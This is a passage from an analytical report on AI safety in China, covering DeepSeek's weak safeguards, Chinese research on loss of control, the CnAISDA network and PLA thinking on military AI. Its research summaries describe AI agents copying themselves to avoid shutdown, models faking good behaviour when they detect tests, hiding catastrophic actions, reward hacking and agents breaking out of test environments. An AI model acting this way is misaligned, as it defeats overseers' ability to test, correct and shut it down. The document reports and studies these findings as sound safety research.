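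DeepSeek's researchers relied on rules that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program runs correctly. These rules are harder to fool than a neural network, but they work only where someone can define a correct answer in advance. For other work, DeepSeek's training software still included a reward model, which was instructed to judge which of two answers was more helpful. The supplement to the Nature paper has a section on reward hacking.

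DeepSeek's engineers therefore knew from their own work that a model can learn to satisfy a measure while ignoring its purpose. In a far more capable system, this tendency is one of the main reasons safety researchers fear losing control. Version 3.0 of China's safety framework cites models that broke out of test environments to raise their scores. But the passages in the R1 report are about improving the model, and they treat reward hacking as a fault that wastes training. An engineer could fix such faults for years without concluding that AI might escape control.

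### From weak safeguards to indifference

The tests support the conclusion that DeepSeek's safeguards against misuse are weak, and that in 2026 they were still weak against anyone who made an effort to get around them. The tests do not show what the company believes about loss of control, because a model that helps with a dangerous request is still doing what its user asked. A developer could worry a lot about losing control of its models and still do poor work on preventing misuse, or the reverse.

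R1's result in Cisco's test does not prove that DeepSeek, or the Chinese government, was indifferent to catastrophe. Llama did almost as badly, and few people would draw that conclusion about Meta or Washington. The more ordinary explanation is that both companies released open weights and put more work into making their models capable than into making them refuse harmful requests.

The inference is stronger for catastrophic misuse, because help with biological weapons could contribute to very large harm. DeepSeek had heard, or could have heard, Amodei's warning by February 2025, yet attacks still overcame V4 Pro's refusals in 2026. DeepSeek may have judged that its models could not yet help anyone build such a weapon, which was Amodei's own view of the models of early 2025. It may also have decided that training an open model to refuse is of little use when users can remove the refusals.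 Or it may have cared too little to do the work. Test scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

If DeepSeek thought refusals were of little use in an open model, it had a reason to do more before publishing the weights. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge and removing hazardous material from its training data would protect the public even after users strip out the refusals. Moonshot removed hazardous hacking material from its training data in October 2026. If DeepSeek published a test of how much its models could help someone make a pathogen, and based a decision on the result, that would be much better evidence of concern than a high refusal rate.

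The tests are also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think about AI risk. Beijing's main chatbot rules cover services offered to the public in China, which is where DeepSeek put its filter. That is consistent with a company protecting what its regulator inspects and leaving the rest to others. Weak safeguards in a downloaded model reveal a gap in Chinese regulation, but the government may have left that gap through inattention, or to help its companies win users abroad, without holding any view on catastrophic risk.

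This evidence supports the careless-developer claim more than the other three. The claim fits DeepSeek well, and the better results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 make DeepSeek's record harder to excuse, since Z.ai was also a Chinese company publishing open weights. Those results are also a reason not to call every Chinese developer careless.

The tests give limited support to the empty-statement claim. DeepSeek joined the industry's safety commitments less than a month before R1 came out, too late to shape that model. But V4 Pro came out more than a year later, and the promise of rigorous testing had still not produced sturdy safeguards. This is evidence about only one company's pledge, and the state's own statements need a separate test. The disbelief and racing claims concern what China's leaders think and would do, which none of these evaluations measured.

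## What research on controlling advanced AI comes from Chinese institutions?

Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories publish dozens of papers a month on the dangers of advanced AI. Some directly study loss of control, including models that revert to earlier behavior after safety training, copy themselves or behave better when they detect a test.

### How much research there is

Concordia AI keeps the main count of this research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It counted nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024, up from about six a month in the seven months before that.

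Concordia counted only papers about frontier systems, mostly large models and AI for scientific research. This kept the list reliable but left out much relevant work on smaller models. To find the main research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who usually guide the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was listed there on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai.

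"Chinese" is a broad label here. One of the eleven, Microsoft Research Asia, belongs to an American company. Another was at ByteDance, but Concordia left it off its map of Chinese groups because researchers based in the United States did the work.

Concordia's 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly counts can be misleading because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, but output has grown roughly fourfold since the 2024 report, which is too much for deadlines to explain.

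Research on controlling advanced AI is still a small part of Chinese AI research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023 and attributed 23% of them to China, or roughly 4,700 a month. The 57 papers are a little over 1% of that monthly figure. The two counts use different years and definitions, so the true share could easily be half or double that.

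There is no good American figure to compare it with. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who visited China in July 2026, says he asked an AI chatbot for one and got an estimate of between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. The estimate is too rough to show more than a probable American lead.

### Content, misuse and loss of control

The monthly totals include work on quite different problems:

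- **Content.** The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, built a test called FLAMES that checks whether a model is harmless and also whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony.
- **Misuse.** The same laboratory's SALAD-Bench includes questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai trained a model to tell legitimate requests about making chemicals from dangerous ones.
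- **Loss of control.** Tianjin University's OpenEval looks for signs of self-awareness, power-seeking and cooperation with other AI systems. Other groups study how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

Concordia AI describes two attempts from early 2025 to solve that last problem. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu asked people to judge a critique of an AI's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and judged more accurately, but current models were poor at criticising their own work this way. Researchers at Alibaba had two strong models debate a question, and found that a weaker model that learned from the debate was better at supervising a stronger one.

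Much jailbreak research could serve any of these purposes. A method that makes a model refuse to explain nerve gas can also make it refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The totals therefore overstate how much work is aimed at keeping AI under human control.

### Peking University: alignment that wears off

Yang Yaodong leads an alignment group at Peking University whose early work included ways for a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Its best-known result, from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is that a model trained to behave well tends to return to its earlier behaviour after further training, even on a little data. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

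Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In alignment training, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The group treats both stages as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. On this view, the model must divide a limited capacity between the large pre-training dataset and the small alignment dataset.

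The group derived mathematically from this that when someone trains the model on new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate roughly inverse to that dataset's size. In a hypothetical case where the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further training that worsens the fit to the pre-training data by 0.01% worsens the fit to the alignment data by about 10%. The derivation rests on an idealised picture of training, but it explains why a few bad examples can undo a great deal of alignment work.

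The group then tested the idea by training models on varying numbers of good examples, such as safe answers, and then on a small number of bad ones. Performance fell quickly until the model was close to its pre-trained behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data, which is a problem for developers who hope that scale will make alignment easier.

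The word "resist" in the title can mislead. The model has no wish to return to its old habits, and the experiments don't show a system hiding its goals from its trainers. The result matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. It also matters for control, since an AI that keeps learning after release might lose its safety training without anyone intending it.

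### Shanghai AI Laboratory: lines that a model must not cross

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It builds on an idea that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier, that AI capability and safety should increase equally, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

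The framework has two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. They produce three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. A model that can plan a cyberattack is more dangerous as an agent with internet access than as a chatbot without it.

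This is more specific than TC260's framework, which has five risk grades, none of which triggers an order to stop. The red zone is also the kind of threshold that companies promised in Seoul. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, no Chinese signatory had produced one by 2025. But a research laboratory can't impose its thresholds on anyone else.

In a technical report, the laboratory and its partners applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and foreign models. They tested seven areas and found no model in the red zone. The results for six of them were:

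- **Cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research:** every model was in the green zone.
- **Self-replication and strategic deception:** most models were green, but some reasoning models were yellow.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were yellow, because they influenced people effectively.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** the testers could not rule out that most models were yellow, and they wanted more detailed study before making a stronger claim.

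The seventh area was collusion, in which several AI systems work together against people's interests.

The laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, software that Britain's AI Security Institute developed. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that the risks it tested for and the methods it used had moved closer to British and American practice. AI Frontiers agrees that the work was a significant step, since Chinese evaluators had previously done little on deception or weapons, but warns that it does not prove that concern is high across China.

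The green results are also out of date. They cover models from mid-2025, and by August 2026 Concordia's own monitoring platform had recorded several models past a key threshold. The framework still gives Chinese developers a public method they could use, and the laboratory could apply it to its own InternLM models.

### Fudan University: can an AI copy itself?

An AI that can copy itself to other machines would be hard to shut down, because people would have to find every copy. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that existing models could do this.

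The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, two open-weight models weaker than the best of the time. Each ran inside an agent program that let it plan, issue computer commands and read the results. The researchers told the agent to replicate itself and then left it alone. To succeed, it had to find its own files, copy them and start a working copy that ran separately from the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine of ten.

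Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not to measure precisely how often it succeeds. Five successes in ten would not be surprising if Llama's true success rate were anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

In two further scenarios, agents replicated themselves to avoid being shut down and to create a chain of copies. The following March, the group extended the test to 32 AI systems, and 11 replicated themselves, including one with a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

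The main objection is to the term "red line". The agents had been told to copy themselves, so the experiments show that they can do it but not that they are inclined to. Their files were on the machine they were using, with no security system in the way, and an engineer could do the same with a short script. A runaway AI would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server, find or pay for other computers, and remain unnoticed on them.

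Britain's AI Security Institute tested those steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025). It concluded that the five frontier models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could complete many of the steps and were improving rapidly. The Fudan result is best read as evidence that the final step, setting up a working copy, had become easy.

The harder steps of self-replication have since become more realistic. The Cognitive Revolution reports that in 2026 Palisade Research, an American group, showed a Chinese open-weight model breaking into another server and installing a copy of itself there. The Fudan group exaggerated what its first test proved, but it was right to study this danger.

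### Models that behave better under test

Members of the Fudan group also studied whether safety tests can be trusted. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025, revised in 2026), they monitored the reasoning that models wrote before answering for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour. Larger models and reasoning models did this more often. Giving a model a simple memory of earlier conversations made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test, and it scored 19% higher on safety.

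This finding weakens every green result in the Shanghai report. If the most capable models are the best at recognising a test, the test is least reliable for the models that most need testing. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists the same problem among its reported cases.

A study from early 2025 with Tsinghua University's Xu Wei as a senior author placed models in simulated wars and pandemics. In 14,400 runs with 12 leading models, many chose catastrophic actions and then tried to conceal them. Models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to this. The scenarios were fictional, and a model may treat a fictional war as a game, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in real use. But nobody had instructed the models to do harm, so the result is more relevant to loss of control than a jailbreak test would be.

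### A company's paper on reward hacking, 2026

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper, whose title begins "No silver bullet", on how to reward coding agents reliably. It is about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. According to Colville, the team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

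Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its program passes an automatic check, and the check wrongly accepts one bad program in a thousand. A human programmer would rarely benefit from that error. But an agent that writes a million bad programs during training will be rewarded for about a thousand of them, and each reward teaches it a little more about what the check misses. A better check lowers that number, but not to zero, and longer training raises it again.

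The team's conclusion matters beyond coding. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. If the Qwen team is right, developers can't rely on a perfect scoring system to prevent such behaviour and need separate barriers around the agent. The finding is also notable because a leading Chinese company published it about its own methods.

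*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) starts from the gap between a model's polite answers and what it represents internally, which ordinary alignment training often neglects. At an event around the World AI Conference in July 2026, Labenz saw researchers present a way of isolating dangerous knowledge in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many smaller networks, each handling part of the work. According to their slide, a developer could switch off or remove the harmful networks while the model is running.

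Labenz compares the work to a technique that AE Studio, an American company, developed with Anthropic. He hopes that technique will let developers publish a model's weights without the few networks that hold dangerous knowledge. If the Chinese method allowed the same, it would suit companies that release open weights. But Labenz could not find a published version of the Chinese method, so nobody outside the team can check how well it separates dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

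### Who pays

The state pays for much of this research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* explains that the largest institutions working on AI safety in China are government bodies or have government backing. None has safety as its main purpose. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also builds models, and CAICT serves the industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops the InternLM models. Safety researchers at these institutions compete with colleagues for money and computing capacity.

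Private donors, who built much of the Western field, play almost no part. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy gives AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money". It attributes the difference mainly to the rules for charities:

- China's Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages gifts to approved causes such as education and health.
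- The Overseas NGO Law of the same year requires foreign non-profits to register or to work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese non-profits that had received 80–90% of their money from abroad came to depend on domestic sources to the same extent.
- Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, and companies gave most of it.

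A graduate who wants to work on AI safety in China has few choices beyond a poorly funded doctorate or a handful of jobs. Unusual ideas are also less likely to be pursued, because no wealthy patron can support them for years before officials or universities take an interest.

One recent exception is an AI safety hub that Tsinghua University's College of AI opened in July 2026. Its organisers said that neither the government nor the university funded it, so Labenz guessed that the money was philanthropic. The organisers named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models, and plan to host foreign researchers and send students abroad. The hub's five founding members include a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

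China also has a commercial AI safety market. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that help companies with the paperwork for registering AI products. Some larger firms offer broader safety services. But regulations shape this market, and they mainly cover content, so it gives companies little reason to pay for research on loss of control.

### From the laboratory to released models

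Company laboratories also contribute, through papers such as Alibaba's and joint projects. In early 2026 Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group developed a five-layer security scheme for the AI agent OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT and two universities found a flaw in OpenClaw and helped fix it. These results reached the product within months because users and regulators were already worried about it.

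There is much less sign of this research in frontier model releases. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

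The figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. It covers several years when Chinese models were too weak to be dangerous, probably includes many minor versions, and doesn't account for any unpublished tests. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable number for American companies. Even so, researchers in Shanghai published a method for testing these dangers in July 2025, and more than a year later no leading company had published a complete set of results for its own model.

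### What the research reveals about Beijing and the companies

A paper about runaway AI is weak evidence of what a government believes. Academics choose subjects that journals and conferences will accept, and AI safety is popular worldwide. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch repeatedly credited American and British groups, so some of the Chinese work may reflect the topic's popularity abroad more than concern within China. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no, seemed surprised that Americans did, and added that people did not read *AI 2027* because it was "too political".

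A country's AI safety research can be a poor guide to its government's views. The United States probably has the largest AI safety field in the world, but President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

The inference is somewhat stronger in China, where the state runs or funds the main institutions and can discourage research it dislikes. The authorities have let scientists publish openly on deception and self-replication, and have given some of them official roles. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote the red lines, and chairs the TC260 group that drafts safety standards. The laboratory, Tsinghua, Peking University and CAICT all belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Officials who wanted to learn about loss of control could easily find researchers who study it.

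This is evidence against the broad claim that Beijing doesn't believe in the danger. A government that regarded the danger as a Western invention would have little reason to support the research or appoint the people leading it to official committees. But it doesn't show that the state considers the problem urgent, because the funding is small and Beijing could multiply it at little cost.

This research makes it harder for Chinese companies to answer the claim that they are careless developers. In 2024 a developer could have argued that testing for deception or self-replication was a foreign speciality that few people in China understood. By 2026 it could hire researchers in Beijing or Shanghai who had designed such tests, and use their published methods.

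## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. Since February 2025 it has represented China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. Several of its leading figures have publicly warned that AI could escape human control. But CnAISDA has no known staff or budget of its own, and it does not test models.

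### Chinese experts want a counterpart

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In May of that year, Chinese academics and industry leaders had already signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a Chinese counterpart to the new institutes.

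The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Several Chinese panellists welcomed it in reply to Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. A month later, the Third Plenum adopted a clause on supervising AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that the leadership might support an institute.

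Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later led the Beijing institute, showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA's Chinese name has the same meaning.

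China had meanwhile missed the start of formal cooperation. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Its ten members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations that observers offered in private. Beijing's bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. Whatever the reason, China now had a motive for creating an institute that was unrelated to fear of AI, because without one it had no seat in these discussions.

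### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its website had appeared a few days earlier, in English only and with many dead links. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the event and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

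The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before *anquan*, while the English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But the founders were not very consistent, since the institute's English report uses both orders.

The speakers also differed in emphasis. Tegmark warned of existential risks from uncontrolled systems, while Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, said that attention to security should help innovation and not become an excuse to sacrifice development.

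CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. The initiative would make the UN the central platform for AI governance, with the safety institutes leading discussions of shared risks. It also calls for cooperation against terrorists' use of AI and for help for countries with less developed AI.

The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may endanger humanity's existence. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, so it commits its supporters to less. Both versions refer to existential risk and call for scientific agreement on red lines.

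Another passage says the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. That is hard to reconcile with the open-weight releases that many Chinese companies rely on. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, defended open models in an article the next day. She acknowledged they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe.

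### Members and their access to power

CnAISDA's eight members are:

- Tsinghua University, which provides its address and telephone number
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which also belongs to that ministry

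CCID stands out among the members because it previously had little role in international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues think it may handle administration or represent development interests among members who mostly work on safety.

The network's leading figures have more influence than the network itself:

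- Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her. The Tsinghua centre she leads, CISS, has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.
- Andrew Yao received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024. That July he told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
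- Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms on human control.
- Yi Zeng sits on the national committee for AI governance and has served on a UN advisory body on AI.
- Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai are the chair and a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group.

Some of this access reaches the Politburo. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and AI pioneer who warns about losing control of AI, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety, but the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

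### CnAISDA and the British institute

Britain set up its institute as a new government organisation with £50 million a year, and it soon had more than 100 full-time staff. It tests frontier models, for example to see whether they would help a novice launch a cyberattack, and studies safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by experts from many countries.

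| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Government organisation | Coalition with government support; exact status unclear |
| Staff | Over 100 in its early period | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Budget | £50 million a year at the start | None of its own as of October 2025 |
| Model testing | Tests frontier models | Leaves testing to its members |
| Standards | Develops testing methods and software | No formal role; two of its experts help lead TC260's group |
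| Diplomacy | One of several functions | Main function |

CnAISDA's coalition structure doesn't prove a lack of seriousness. Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and a coalition spared Beijing from choosing among rivals. China does test models, but companies register for the 2026 safety assessments with CAICT rather than CnAISDA, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CnAISDA has no known power to demand access to a company's model or delay a release.

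According to AI Frontiers, many observers had expected the Third Plenum's promise of a supervision system to produce a body that tested frontier models. The association is instead a platform for dialogue with foreigners.

### What it has done since

CnAISDA ran a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said there that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed the government's support before. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the commission might be the sponsor.

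The session's most concrete result was a revised version of the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. The revision added promises by companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields", assess misuse in high-risk settings and take part in international dialogues. However, it did not define the frontier risks, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and embodied AI. A new website listed 43 common practices for keeping the promises, but Concordia AI found these practices too generic to show what individual companies do.

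Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI counted the original 17 companies, including DeepSeek, plus five new ones, including Honor and ZTE. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The website may have carried over the old names.

A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety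 work is.

The participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, but the organisers announced no agreement or joint test. The United States made such work harder in March 2025 when it put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it discourages technical cooperation. Other countries are freer to cooperate, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red teaming.

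CnAISDA's formal position does not seem to have changed in 2026. In July it had the same eight members and still described itself as a collaborative network. It promised to advance research on evaluating frontier AI and to promote safety standards. This work would go beyond diplomacy, but CnAISDA announced no staff or money for it.

China gave much more formal standing to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it founded two days before the evening meeting. Its members are countries, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Beijing was evidently willing to put more prestige behind spreading AI to developing countries than behind a safety institute.

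### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of CnAISDA's leading figures have spoken more bluntly in a separate, unofficial forum. Bengio, Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. At its first meeting, in Oxford, participants declared that only coordinated global action could prevent uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

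Two meetings followed in 2024, in Beijing and Venice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reports in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* that each of the first three meetings produced a statement expressing strong concern and calling for international cooperation, and that BAAI was closely involved. Xue signed two of the three statements.

Earlier statements, including the one from Beijing, had placed the dangers largely in the future. At the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked developers to provide assurance that their systems were safe, and called for red lines on AI behaviour that the world could verify. Yao, Xue and Fu signed, together with Hinton, Bengio and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun.

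In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and turned mainly to misuse. Participants expected people with very limited resources to gain, within a year, some hacking abilities that previously only states had. They wanted thresholds, backed by a legal compact and not just voluntary promises, that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They called such delays particularly important for open-weight models and recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from those models' training data. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as a later danger.

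These statements are better evidence of sincerity than the Paris initiative. Yao and Zhang helped draft a demand that would slow the release of open models, the kind that has made Chinese companies popular abroad. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in Chinese as well as English, so the warning was not only for foreigners. But the participants spoke for themselves, and the statements don't bind the Chinese government.

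### Official concern or a diplomatic front?

CnAISDA's focus is some evidence that Chinese officials are concerned about AI risk. Singer and colleagues note that it raised existential risk at its launch, whereas France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025. Two months after CnAISDA's launch, the official summary of the Politburo's session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a hint that CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

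The timing only weakly supports that idea. The government published its emergency plan, which lists AI as a risk, two weeks after the Paris launch and must have drafted much of it earlier. The same experts could have influenced the plan through their other posts, but CnAISDA itself is very unlikely to have done so.

One argument that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front is that it opened abroad with an English website and had no staff or budget eight months later. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. The Singaporean news outlet CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. CAICT, a member of the network, probably wrote the study that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

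CnAISDA's existence is little evidence that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI, because a government that only wanted a place in international discussions would also have wanted such a body. The choice of people is slightly better evidence. Beijing let people who speak openly of human extinction represent the country, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the idea absurd or harmful. But foreign safety institutes were most likely to welcome such people, so a government interested only in appearances might have chosen them too.

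The description "little power at home" fits CnAISDA better than it fits its members. Without the association, Zhou and Wei could still put warnings about loss of control into Chinese standards, and CAICT could keep testing companies' models.

More money for CnAISDA would be weak evidence of official concern unless it came with authority, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT already have testers. A stronger sign would be the power to examine a company's most capable model before release and delay the release if the results were bad. The London participants asked governments for something close to that. Seventeen months after the Paris launch, CnAISDA had announced no such power.

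## Does China's military worry about losing control of AI?

China's civilian AI rules reveal little about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), because the Party's Central Military Commission regulates the armed forces separately. Outsiders can instead read what Chinese officers, defence engineers and military academics write for one another, and what diplomats have promised abroad. The military writers often worry that a weapon will fail to respond to commands, or that a war will escalate too fast for anyone to stop, but they seldom discuss an AI that escapes human control altogether.

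### Intelligentized warfare

"Intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for war that uses AI throughout sensing, command and weapons. Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization (the use of information technology to improve command and precision strikes) and intelligentization. The related term "military intelligentization" covers every military use of AI, including training and logistics.

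Xi Jinping gave the idea its political weight at the Party Congress of October 2017, when he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, quotes the phrase from his report. Takagi (2025) writes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that the congress did not mention the concept, but this claim seems to be a mistake. The government's 2019 defence white paper placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. Xi used the term three times at the next congress, in 2022.

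Researchers disagree about how far intelligentized warfare has become PLA doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a decisive turn in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. That book, published by the PLA's National Defense University, treats intelligentized warfare as the main form of future conflict. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war, and that its definitions are deliberately vague. Both can be right, because the PLA has officially adopted the goal but has not published rules on which decisions a machine may make.

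### The promise of faster decisions

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed the military use of AI. Of the main uses, decision-making was the most common, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27.

Writers in PLA Daily argue that a commander who decides faster than the enemy can seize the initiative. Some expect AI to take over command in stages. At first, officers would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model would draft plans for reconnaissance, firing and whole operations. In the last stage, AI would dominate battlefield decisions from planning to combat.

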